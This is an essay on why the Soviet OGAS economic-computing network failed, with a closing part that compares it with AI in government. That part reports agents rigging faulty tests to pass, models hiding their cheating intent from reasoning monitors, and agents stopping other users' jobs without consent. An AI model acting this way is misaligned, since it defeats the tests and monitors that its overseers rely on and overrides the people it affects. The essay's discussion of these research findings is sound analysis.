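Glushkov remembered presenting the plan to the Presidium of the Council of Ministers in November 1964, but Kuteinikov dates the meeting that turned it down to July 1965. If Glushkov was right, the refusal came a month after Khrushchev's fall and may have been a side effect of the change of leaders. The July date is two months before Prime Minister Kosygin launched his economic reform, which makes it more likely that the government was choosing between the plan and the reform. Either way, the ministers gave the plan to Starovsky's agency to rework.

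The statisticians studied the flow of documents in two remote places, Arkhangelsk in the far north and Nukus in Central Asia. By Glushkov's account, they estimated that clerks with mechanical calculators did 50 operations on each digit or letter and that computers would for some reason need ten times as many, so they concluded that each place needed a machine doing 2,000 operations a second. Even two hundred offices with that load would have used less than half the capacity of one BESM-6. Glushkov estimated that managing the whole economy would take about 300 million operations a second. The estimates differ so much because the statisticians had measured the work of processing existing reports, while he had estimated the work of calculating a plan.

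Gosplan's chairman had experts review the statisticians' version in the autumn of 1966. Glushkov says he was asked to chair the commission and refused on ethical grounds. The members rejected the version, remarking that Glushkov's at least had planning in it. Glushkov wanted them to mark the work unsatisfactory but let the engineers begin the technical design. They recorded his view as a dissenting opinion and told Gosplan to start again.

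Gosplan took until 1968 to propose that every ministry build its own system, to be joined to the others later. Glushkov compared the outcome to *solyanka*, a soup of whatever is at hand, and thought Gosplan had simply got rid of the job. A more generous reading is that separate systems could prepare the way for a national one. Safronov (2019) treats the system Gosplan later built for its own calculations as, in the words of his title, *a Necessary Step* towards the national system. A network needs something to connect, and an agency is unlikely to know what it needs from other agencies' computers until it has used its own.

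### The reform that cost only paper

Several economists who favoured the coming reform, including Evsei Liberman, Viktor Belkin and Igor Birman, opposed Glushkov from 1964. Kosygin, whom Glushkov considered a practical man, asked what the network would cost, and Glushkov told him 20 billion rubles. Glushkov recalled bitterly that the economists told Kosygin their reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree.

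Their argument about incentives was stronger than their argument about price. Moscow can use a computer to find out that a factory is wasting steel, but the manager has no reason to save it unless he or his workers gain by doing so. Better information at the centre might even make things worse for him, since ministers who can see more can also give more orders. Kuteinikov accepts part of this, writing that an automated system could supply exact calculations but could not by itself give anyone an incentive to raise productivity. Glushkov could have answered that the reform was not free either, because a manager who works for profit under badly set prices makes the wrong goods, and somebody has to calculate better prices.

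The reform also removed the regional structure around which Glushkov had designed his network. In 1957 Khrushchev had replaced most industrial ministries with regional economic councils, and the 1964 plan put a computing centre in each region to link the councils. In autumn 1965 the leadership abolished the councils and brought the ministries back. A factory in Kharkiv now answered to a ministry in Moscow, and the regional centres no longer matched any chain of command. Kuteinikov notes that from then on officials left the word "unified" out of the network's name.

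Glushkov had designed OGAS around one way of dividing up the country, and the government switched to another for its own reasons. This part of the defeat can be explained without anyone having set out to block the project.

### The Politburo in October 1970

At the end of the 1960s Soviet leaders heard that the Americans were about to connect computers in several cities through ARPANET, a network paid for by the Defense Department. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, one of the party's secretaries. When Kirilenko offered to set up a commission, Glushkov begged him not to, saying that commissions ruined everything. Kirilenko set one up anyway, with Vladimir Kirillin, who ran the State Committee for Science and Technology, as chairman and Glushkov as his deputy.

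Conditions had also improved because the reform of 1965 was fading, the leadership was returning to central control, and Soviet industry was preparing to make a new series of computers modelled on the IBM 360. Glushkov now concentrated on who would run the system. He wanted a new State Committee for improving management (Goskomupr), with ten to fifteen existing research institutes under it. He says that every member of the commission agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

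CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* dates the decisive Politburo meeting to the morning of 1 October 1970. Kuteinikov says only that it took place between 28 September and 8 October, the date of the resulting party and government decree. Glushkov remembered that Kosygin was away at the funeral of the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, held on 1 October, so the exact date is plausible. Brezhnev was in Baku for an anniversary, and Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, chaired the meeting.

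According to Glushkov, Garbuzov began by describing a poultry farm he had visited near Minsk, where a computer played music when a hen laid an egg and turned the lights on and off. Production had gone up, and Garbuzov said the country should automate all its poultry farms before considering anything as foolish as a national system. Glushkov laughed aloud, Garbuzov rebuked him, and Suslov reminded Garbuzov that he was not chairing the meeting.

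Glushkov thought the speech was a joke, but a finance minister might well have made the same point seriously. Anyone could compare the hen house's cost with its result, while Glushkov was asking for billions based on a forecast.

The Politburo accepted a counter-proposal that reduced Goskomupr to a department of Kirillin's committee, dropped the economic models again, and kept only a plan for a network of computing centres. Suslov said that they might be making a mistake, but that the full project required too great a transformation for the time being. Glushkov replied that the economy would be in such trouble by the second half of the 1970s that they would have to return to the question. He recalled this in 1982, when the trouble was plain to see, and may have made his prediction more precise in the retelling.

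### Garbuzov's warning

Glushkov heard two years later that Garbuzov had also spoken to Kosygin in private. Garbuzov supposedly told him that the party's Central Committee would use Goskomupr to monitor the economic decisions of Kosygin and his ministers. Glushkov believed this had turned Kosygin against the plan. The story is hearsay, but the fear had some basis.

In 1969 Fedorenko, the director of CEMI, suggested an information system for the Central Committee's own staff. Pivovarov has published the documents that followed in *Из истории создания Информационно-вычислительного центра ЦК КПСС* (2023), a paper on the origins of the party's computing centre. On 6 January 1970 the Central Committee's Secretariat, with Suslov in the chair, approved the centre and ordered strict secrecy. The centre was to keep records on party members and senior officials, sort letters from citizens, and receive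 economic data from the ministries' main computing centres. Glushkov joined the project in August with more ambitious plans for it.

Two months before the Politburo met, the man who wanted a new committee with access to everybody's figures was also working on a computer centre for the party. Nobody has shown that Garbuzov had this in mind. But the party already told ministers what to achieve and left them to answer for the results. With the figures, its staff could also have disputed every decision. A prime minister had good reason to resist that, but also a less good one, because the same figures would have made the government's mistakes harder to hide.

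Neither side in the dispute proposed to let the public see the figures. Mamali, citing Peters's book, reports that Glushkov wanted the state to keep a dossier on every worker. When an article in *The Guardian* called the network a KGB scheme for tracking what citizens thought, Glushkov treated it as an attack on Soviet prosperity. He even suspected that disinformation from the CIA, whose analysts' warnings had alarmed Washington in 1962, had influenced the Central Committee against computers. He offered no proof, which is a reason to be careful with his account of other people's motives.

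### Every ministry its own system

In November Kirilenko told Glushkov that Brezhnev had approved him as Kirillin's first deputy. Glushkov refused. He said that nobody in such a post could build even a simple rocket, let alone a new way of running the economy, and that he and Kirilenko would both take the blame. Kirilenko argued with him for an hour and did not say goodbye. Glushkov later agreed to direct the scientific work of the institute that was to design the system.

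The decree of 8 October had ordered at least 1,600 ASUs within five years, and the ministries complied with that part. Kuteinikov counts 6,900 systems between 1966 and June 1984, including more than 3,300 in enterprises and about 3,200 in government departments. Construction of the network meant to connect them began only in the late 1970s. In December 1978, centres in Moscow, Riga, Kyiv, Tashkent and Tomsk exchanged data between their computers. By 1985 the country had 21 of the 200 planned shared regional centres.

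Glushkov's institute had tried to standardise the separate systems. At the end of the 1960s it designed the Kuntsevo system as a standard for factories that made machinery and instruments, and a decree named it as the basis for 600 systems in nine defence ministries. Glushkov recalled that only the Ministry of Machine Building took this up properly. Ministries that already had their own systems did not want to change them.

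Ministers could defend this on practical grounds. A minister answered for his branch's output and would not want to wait for a shared centre to repair its computer before he could pay wages. A system designed for shipyards was also of limited use to a shoe factory. The less respectable reason was that ministers and managers depended on knowing more than their superiors. The economist Grigory Khanin, whom Kuteinikov cites, thinks officials feared that scientists with an automated system would discover how badly the national figures were distorted.

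Gerovitch describes the consequences in the Nautilus article *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). Each ministry guarded its information and built its own system, which could not work with the others. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron. Gerovitch reports that the number of documents in circulation rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s. That would be eight a day for every Soviet citizen, and officials may have changed what they counted as a document.

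Glushkov and his colleagues completed a full draft in December 1980, and the government approved it. By then they had conceded that ministries could keep their own centres, which raised the cost eightfold. Instead of managing the economy, the system would only supply existing offices with data and calculations. In 1985 Kitov, who had written to Khrushchev 26 years earlier, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev to try to revive the idea. In June 1987 a new law gave enterprises the right to plan their own production, which left little for a central system to manage. Personal computers had also made the design obsolete.

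### Reform, rivalry or bad machines

Historians have offered different reasons for the failure. In *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, Gerovitch (2008) followed the proposals through the party and government offices that revised them. He concluded that the scientists had hoped to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined" (quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*, 2020). On this view, officials would accept a network once they had removed anything that might change their own position.

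Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, put more weight on unregulated competition and fights over resources between institutions. He contrasted this with ARPANET, which grew out of well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers. Glushkov gave a similar explanation. He said the designers of the Soviet rockets and the atomic bomb each had a patron in the Politburo who could settle a dispute at once, and he had none. He once calculated his efficiency as an organiser at four per cent, because he had to talk to 25 officials before the government would consider a single problem.

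In Hutchings's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, Peters adds that the failure was not inevitable. He says that unsettled institutions made it possible to network the Soviet economy and were also the reason it never happened. His warning against treating the outcome as inevitable is fair, but his explanation is hard to test because it would fit a success equally well.

The third explanation is poor equipment. Pivovarov says the first plan stalled because of weak computers, red tape and the lack of any experience in linking different agencies' systems. In 1968 Lithuania had only nine computers. Kuteinikov lists too little memory, unreliable accessories, poor software and a shortage of specialists. Poor equipment is enough to explain why nobody could have delivered Glushkov's full network on time, but not why ministries that did have computers refused a common standard. Soviet engineers had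 also built impressive computer-controlled air and missile defences in the 1950s, though for a single, well-funded owner. ARPANET's first aim was only to let research groups share machines, and a Soviet network of that size would have been feasible.

In October 1970 the Politburo dropped the models and the new committee but kept the network, which fits Gerovitch's account. But if control had been the only obstacle, officials should then have built the harmless network that remained. They hardly began it for the rest of the decade, and Peters's account, which stresses rivalry over money and standards, explains that delay better.

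The proposals can also be sorted by who would have run the system.

| Proposal | Who would have run it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kitov's network, 1959 | Ministry of Defence, with civilian users | A commission of the same ministry condemned it |
| Glushkov's network, 1964 | A new state committee | The government rejected it |
| The statisticians' version, 1966 | Central Statistical Administration | Experts from other bodies rejected it |
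| Gosplan's version, 1968 | Each ministry separately | The government accepted it |
| The party's computing centre, January 1970 | The Central Committee's staff | The Central Committee's Secretariat approved it |
| Goskomupr, October 1970 | A new state committee | The Politburo reduced it to a department |
| Compromise draft, 1980 | Ministries, with some shared centres | The government approved it, and about a tenth of the shared centres were ready by 1985 |

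The proposals that were approved were those whose future owners were present when the decision was made. Kitov's was the exception. The generals would have owned his network and still refused it, but he had proposed that they share it with civilian users and had included a list of their failings. This supports the suspicion that people in power readily accept computers they control and object to those controlled by others, though in these cases the others were always another group of officials. None of these plans gave a machine the power to overrule a minister, so the Soviet record offers little evidence of how ministers would have treated one that did.

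The Politburo's papers on the meeting would show whether Garbuzov objected there to the cost or to the new committee's powers. The ministries' written comments on the 1964 and 1970 drafts might be more useful, since officials who object to the cost usually propose a cheaper version, while those who object to losing control propose a different owner. The surviving systems could also help test whether weak machines or rivalry between ministries was the main obstacle. If weak machines were, the best-equipped computing centres should have been linked first, whichever ministry they belonged to. If rivalry was, two poorly equipped centres under one minister should have exchanged data before two good ones under different ministers. The files of the five centres that exchanged data in 1978 would be a good place to start.

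## What the debates foresaw about AI, and what they missed

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister, which no Soviet planner had done. Diella already helped citizens obtain documents on the government's website. To end corruption, Rama promised to move decisions on public tenders step by step from the ministries to Diella, an arrangement Lem would have called electrocracy.

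### Albania's procurement minister

The state's information technology agency built Diella, Albania's AI minister, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). In January 2026, Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. A year after Diella's appointment, prosecutors were investigating the same agency over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The investigation means that a system meant to stop corrupt officials came from an agency whose own officials are under suspicion, though it does not prove Sula's claim.

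Fourteen months after Diella became a minister in Albania, officials still did the work and made the decisions. On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. In his speech, printed in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to begin building the electronic system. The agency's summary adds that people will continue to make the decisions. Diella is to collect firms' details from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to gather certificates, and to oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the review of bids. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

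Rama presented the system as a step towards European Union membership. It also resembles Glushkov's common data bank and would share that scheme's weakness. It could expose a bidder whose claims contradict the tax register, but it would have more trouble detecting a specification that an official had written to suit one firm, because every entry in the registers would be true.

In the same speech Rama said that procedures without open competition had fallen from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the past year. If the figures are right, people achieved most of that reduction before Diella existed. He also said that 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had attracted only one bid in 2025, against 32.3 per cent in the European Union. An official under pressure to reduce the share of single-bid contracts can look for more competitors or ask a friend of the favoured firm to submit a losing bid.

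### Passing a faulty test

Some AI systems earn passing scores by exploiting flaws in the tests that grade their work, much as Soviet managers did with their output targets. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on how it spreads, involving 20,111 AI agents. These agents are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, that can also read files, write code and run tests.

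Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong. Suppose the program has to add two numbers, and the faulty test expects 2 + 2 to give 5, so correct code fails it. An honest agent submits the correct code anyway, or stops and reports the fault. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 when the inputs are 2 and 2, which the instructions explicitly forbade. In many of the experiments, agents could also see their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not.

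| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest code | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Code from six neighbours in a network of 256, none of whom had cheated | 2% |
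| The same, but with at least one neighbour who had cheated | 44% |

The rows come from separate experiments with the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, that an accepted cheat shows what the system tolerates and that it shows how to pass. The rejected cheats support the second, since a third of the agents copied a method the reviewer had turned down.

Vaid compares the agents to people who follow what their group does, and does not mention planning. But the set-up is close to Lem's example of the ministry that orders ten bridges and allots steel for seven, because in both cases the target can be met only by breaking the rules. Seeing teammates submit correct code and fail was enough to make some agents cheat. With six such failures on record, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

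The habit was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid also cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and gave every agent a test that honest code could not pass, so the results are good evidence that cheating spreads quickly once it succeeds, but weaker evidence of how often it starts in ordinary work.

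Officials could cause the same trouble for governments that rely on language models. The political scientist Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, the statistician who estimated how long a Soviet plan would take to compute, make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to doctor the figures. If the leaders ask a language model for an assessment instead, officials can have their staff write the documents that the model will read. Farrell and Shalizi compare this to communist planning. In Maoist China, inflated harvest reports led the central government to take the grain, and more than 30 million people starved. Their forecast about language models is an inference from such cases, since nobody has yet run a province this way.

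### One coordinator or many agents

Glushkov wanted one system to track the whole economy, while Hayek thought people on the spot should make the decisions. AI agents allow researchers to compare central and separate control on a small scale. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of users a shared resource that could not satisfy all of them. In one version, a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In tests with five models and 77 scenarios, the coordinator produced better results for the group in all four kinds of setting.

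Claude Opus 5's results in three of the settings show the gap and how far the researchers could close it. For the computing budget and the software changes, the percentage is the share of the best possible value. For the clinic, it is the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with help |
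|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | Above the coordinator in groups of four and eight, with a lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Software changes competing for a release deadline | 92 | 81 | 97, with a lead agent and a list of priorities |
| A fully booked clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 95.3, with three extra instructions |

In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents often placed the order before reading a message about it.

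Larger groups also made agents passive. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on OpenAI's and Qwen's models had the opposite fault, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a planner who looked only at the total score would have counted it as an improvement.

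Glushkov could have welcomed the coordinator's success, but the coordinator read truthful descriptions of every user's jobs, which Gosplan never had. The experimenters also decided in advance how much each job was worth, which CEMI's economists never managed to do for a country. The results do not count against Hayek's case for markets either, because Paliskara and colleagues were not testing economic planning and gave the separate agents no prices to trade at.

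Separate agents can also fail because they are too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents shared a record and each chose where to send a request. Each group could complete at most eight jobs. Groups of one model, Sol, completed 6 on average. The average fell to 5.1 when every agent in a group was shown the same number, and rose to 7.25 when each was shown a different one. Gemini, another model, also did best with different numbers, while Haiku made the same choice regardless of the numbers. Hayek's foreman and dispatcher act differently because they know different things. Copies of one model with the same information tend to make the same choice, so a million agents from one company would not necessarily restore the variety he valued.

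### Reading and correcting the regulator

Lem's description of a regulator that is a black box even to its makers fits language models well, though it did not fit OGAS. Engineers know every arithmetic step such a model performs, but they do not fully understand the internal summaries of its data that the model forms in training. Farrell and Shalizi explain that some of these summaries may correspond to no human concept, and that researchers can identify others only roughly.

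Researchers can still read part of a model's internal state. Vaid trained a detector on the internal numbers of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, when it is told that cheating is permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), a cheat labeled as accepted in the record scored 0.49, and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The model apparently represented the label as something close to permission to cheat.

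Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In a 2025 experiment that Vaid describes, Baker and colleagues used a monitor that detected cheating by reading this reasoning. They then reduced a model's reward during training whenever the monitor caught it. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

A model can learn to hide cheating without any malice, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward, and a cheat with innocent-looking reasoning earns it as surely as an honest solution does. Developers can check a model's aims by reading its written reasoning, but if they then train the model against what they find, the fault may remain while the reasoning stops revealing it.

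Lem foresaw part of this, because his regulator also looked for a way around each refusal. But the regulator published its plans, and Lem did not expect that correcting a machine might make its explanations less truthful.

Some corrections work, especially early ones. In an experiment by Vaid where the record carried no labels, a teammate's cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But in another experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20 per cent after the same warning if the cheat was unlabelled. Lem worried that human advisers would not know whether to pull the brake, and these results suggest that timing also matters a great deal.

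### Comfort and influence

The Luzanians in Lem's *Observation on the Spot* hand over their research to devices and can no longer say who directs whom. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar loss of control without any fictional technology. People influence the economy, the culture and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems depend on them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably content. If AI does more of the work, employers and governments need people less. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens.

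On this account, each company or ministry replaces people because it gains by doing so, and losing influence in one area makes the losses in others worse. This requires neither a hostile machine nor a single breakthrough. The argument also does not depend on the novelists' idea that comfort makes people soft. Lem's Bregg finds a world without much curiosity, but a curious and energetic population could still lose its influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, because their argument is about bargaining power, not character. Apollo, the pensioner in the Strugatskys' *The Second Invasion from Mars*, comes closer to their point when he sees no loss in Martian rule because he never had a say before.

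*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted technical progress while people gradually lose power. That is a large assumption, because people who are losing their livelihoods can strike or vote for restrictions long before the process is complete, and either could slow the technology down. But strikes work only while the strikers' labor is still needed, so people would have to act early.

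Most measured evidence of dependence on AI concerns particular skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the drop might not all be loss of skill. A doctor who has lost some skill can still switch the system off, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose the power to make such choices. To test that fear, researchers would have to follow governments over years and see whether they answer less to voters as they come to depend less on voters' work and taxes.

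### Trained goals, private owners and willing customers

CEMI's economists expected to give the computer a written goal. Companies instead train language models to predict human text, then to produce answers that human judges prefer. The models' tendencies come from this training, and nobody lists them in advance. Lem expected a regulator to learn its methods, but its makers still gave it a definite task, such as keeping the economy steady.

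Wiener warned of machines that would obey their instructions too literally, like the monkey's paw. Vaid's agents failed differently, because they were clearly told not to cheat but did so once the record showed that cheating passed. For such systems, a written rule is only one influence on behaviour, and a visible example can outweigh it.

In his quarrel with the cyberneticians, Ilyenkov held that a machine could think only as part of a civilisation of machines. Companies have instead trained machines on the written record of human civilisation, a possibility he did not consider. Farrell and Shalizi, drawing on Herbert Simon, nevertheless come close to Ilyenkov's view that thinking happens between people. They argue that a language model connects its users with the people who wrote its training texts, and they class it with libraries, markets and bureaucracies as a "social technology".

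The planners also assumed that the state would own the computers. Most of the novelists gave them to a government or an alien power, though Lem's discussion of the privately owned steel mill was a rare exception. Albania's AI minister runs on technology from two American companies. Officials in Moscow fought over which of their offices would control the system, but a small country today may find that none of its offices controls the system it uses. Hasanaliaj, in *Albania's AI Turn* (2026), asks who is in charge there when algorithms shape decisions.

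DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal administration, used language models for many tasks, often very badly according to Farrell and Shalizi. They think speculation from the AI industry about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything, helped to inspire the project. Someone close to it told one of them that dismissing large numbers of experts did not matter, because such AI would arrive in 2026 and most of their jobs would disappear anyway.

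In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell contrasts DOGE's supporters, who wanted officials to carry out the leader's orders, with other reformers, who want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public. He suspects that this matches the difference between the Soviet ambition to plan everything and Stafford Beer's management cybernetics, but adds that it would take much more work to establish. Glushkov fits this description of Soviet planning fairly well, since he wanted to schedule every official's day, but CEMI's economists do not, because they wanted enterprises to make more of their own decisions.

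Above all, the planners failed to foresee that people might adopt the machines without being ordered to. Soviet ministries installed ASUs to meet a number set by decree, whereas AI agents are spreading because individuals and firms find them useful. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that the coding tool Claude Code would write over a fifth of the public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, by the end of 2026. They also note that several people's agents can already add to a shared food delivery order.

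The Strugatskys foresaw this better than the planners did. Their farmers like the Martians' blue grain so much that they round up the partisans. But the Strugatskys' strongest objection to Progressors was that nobody had invited the Progressors. That objection is weaker against a product people choose, but it is just as strong for everyone else the choice affects. In the clinic experiment, an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving someone else's existing appointment, and that person had not asked for an agent.

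### The case against the comparison

Some researchers think stories about governing machines distract from the institutions that will decide how people use AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform institutions, and they consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence.

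*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that both hopeful and fearful visions of AI treat it as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Lem's Golem fits that description. Farrell and Shalizi go further and call it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents.

Farrell and Shalizi also make an argument that would apply to a governing machine of any ability. Officials constantly choose between aims that share no common measure, as when the American public works agency of the 1930s had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. Calculation alone cannot determine how much one aim is worth in terms of another, as the quarrel over the Soviet optimality criterion illustrates. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* reports that Aaron Benanav thinks capitalism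 and state socialism both organised production around a single measure, profit in one case and gross output in the other. He proposes an economy with several measures, though somebody would still have to weigh them against each other.

The history of OGAS supports the view of Kapoor and colleagues, because rivalry between ministries delayed the network for years. Albania announced its AI minister in a day, but more than a year later it was still only preparing to build the system.

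However, institutions do not slow everything equally. No ministry had to approve the agents that already write code, and cheating spread through Vaid's teams within a few rounds of work. Kapoor and colleagues also point to a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents. Kapoor's group intends to repeat the trials with newer models, and such results go out of date quickly. Government consists largely of open-ended tasks, so an administration that wants to use AI soon will be tempted to pick a numerical target it can check.
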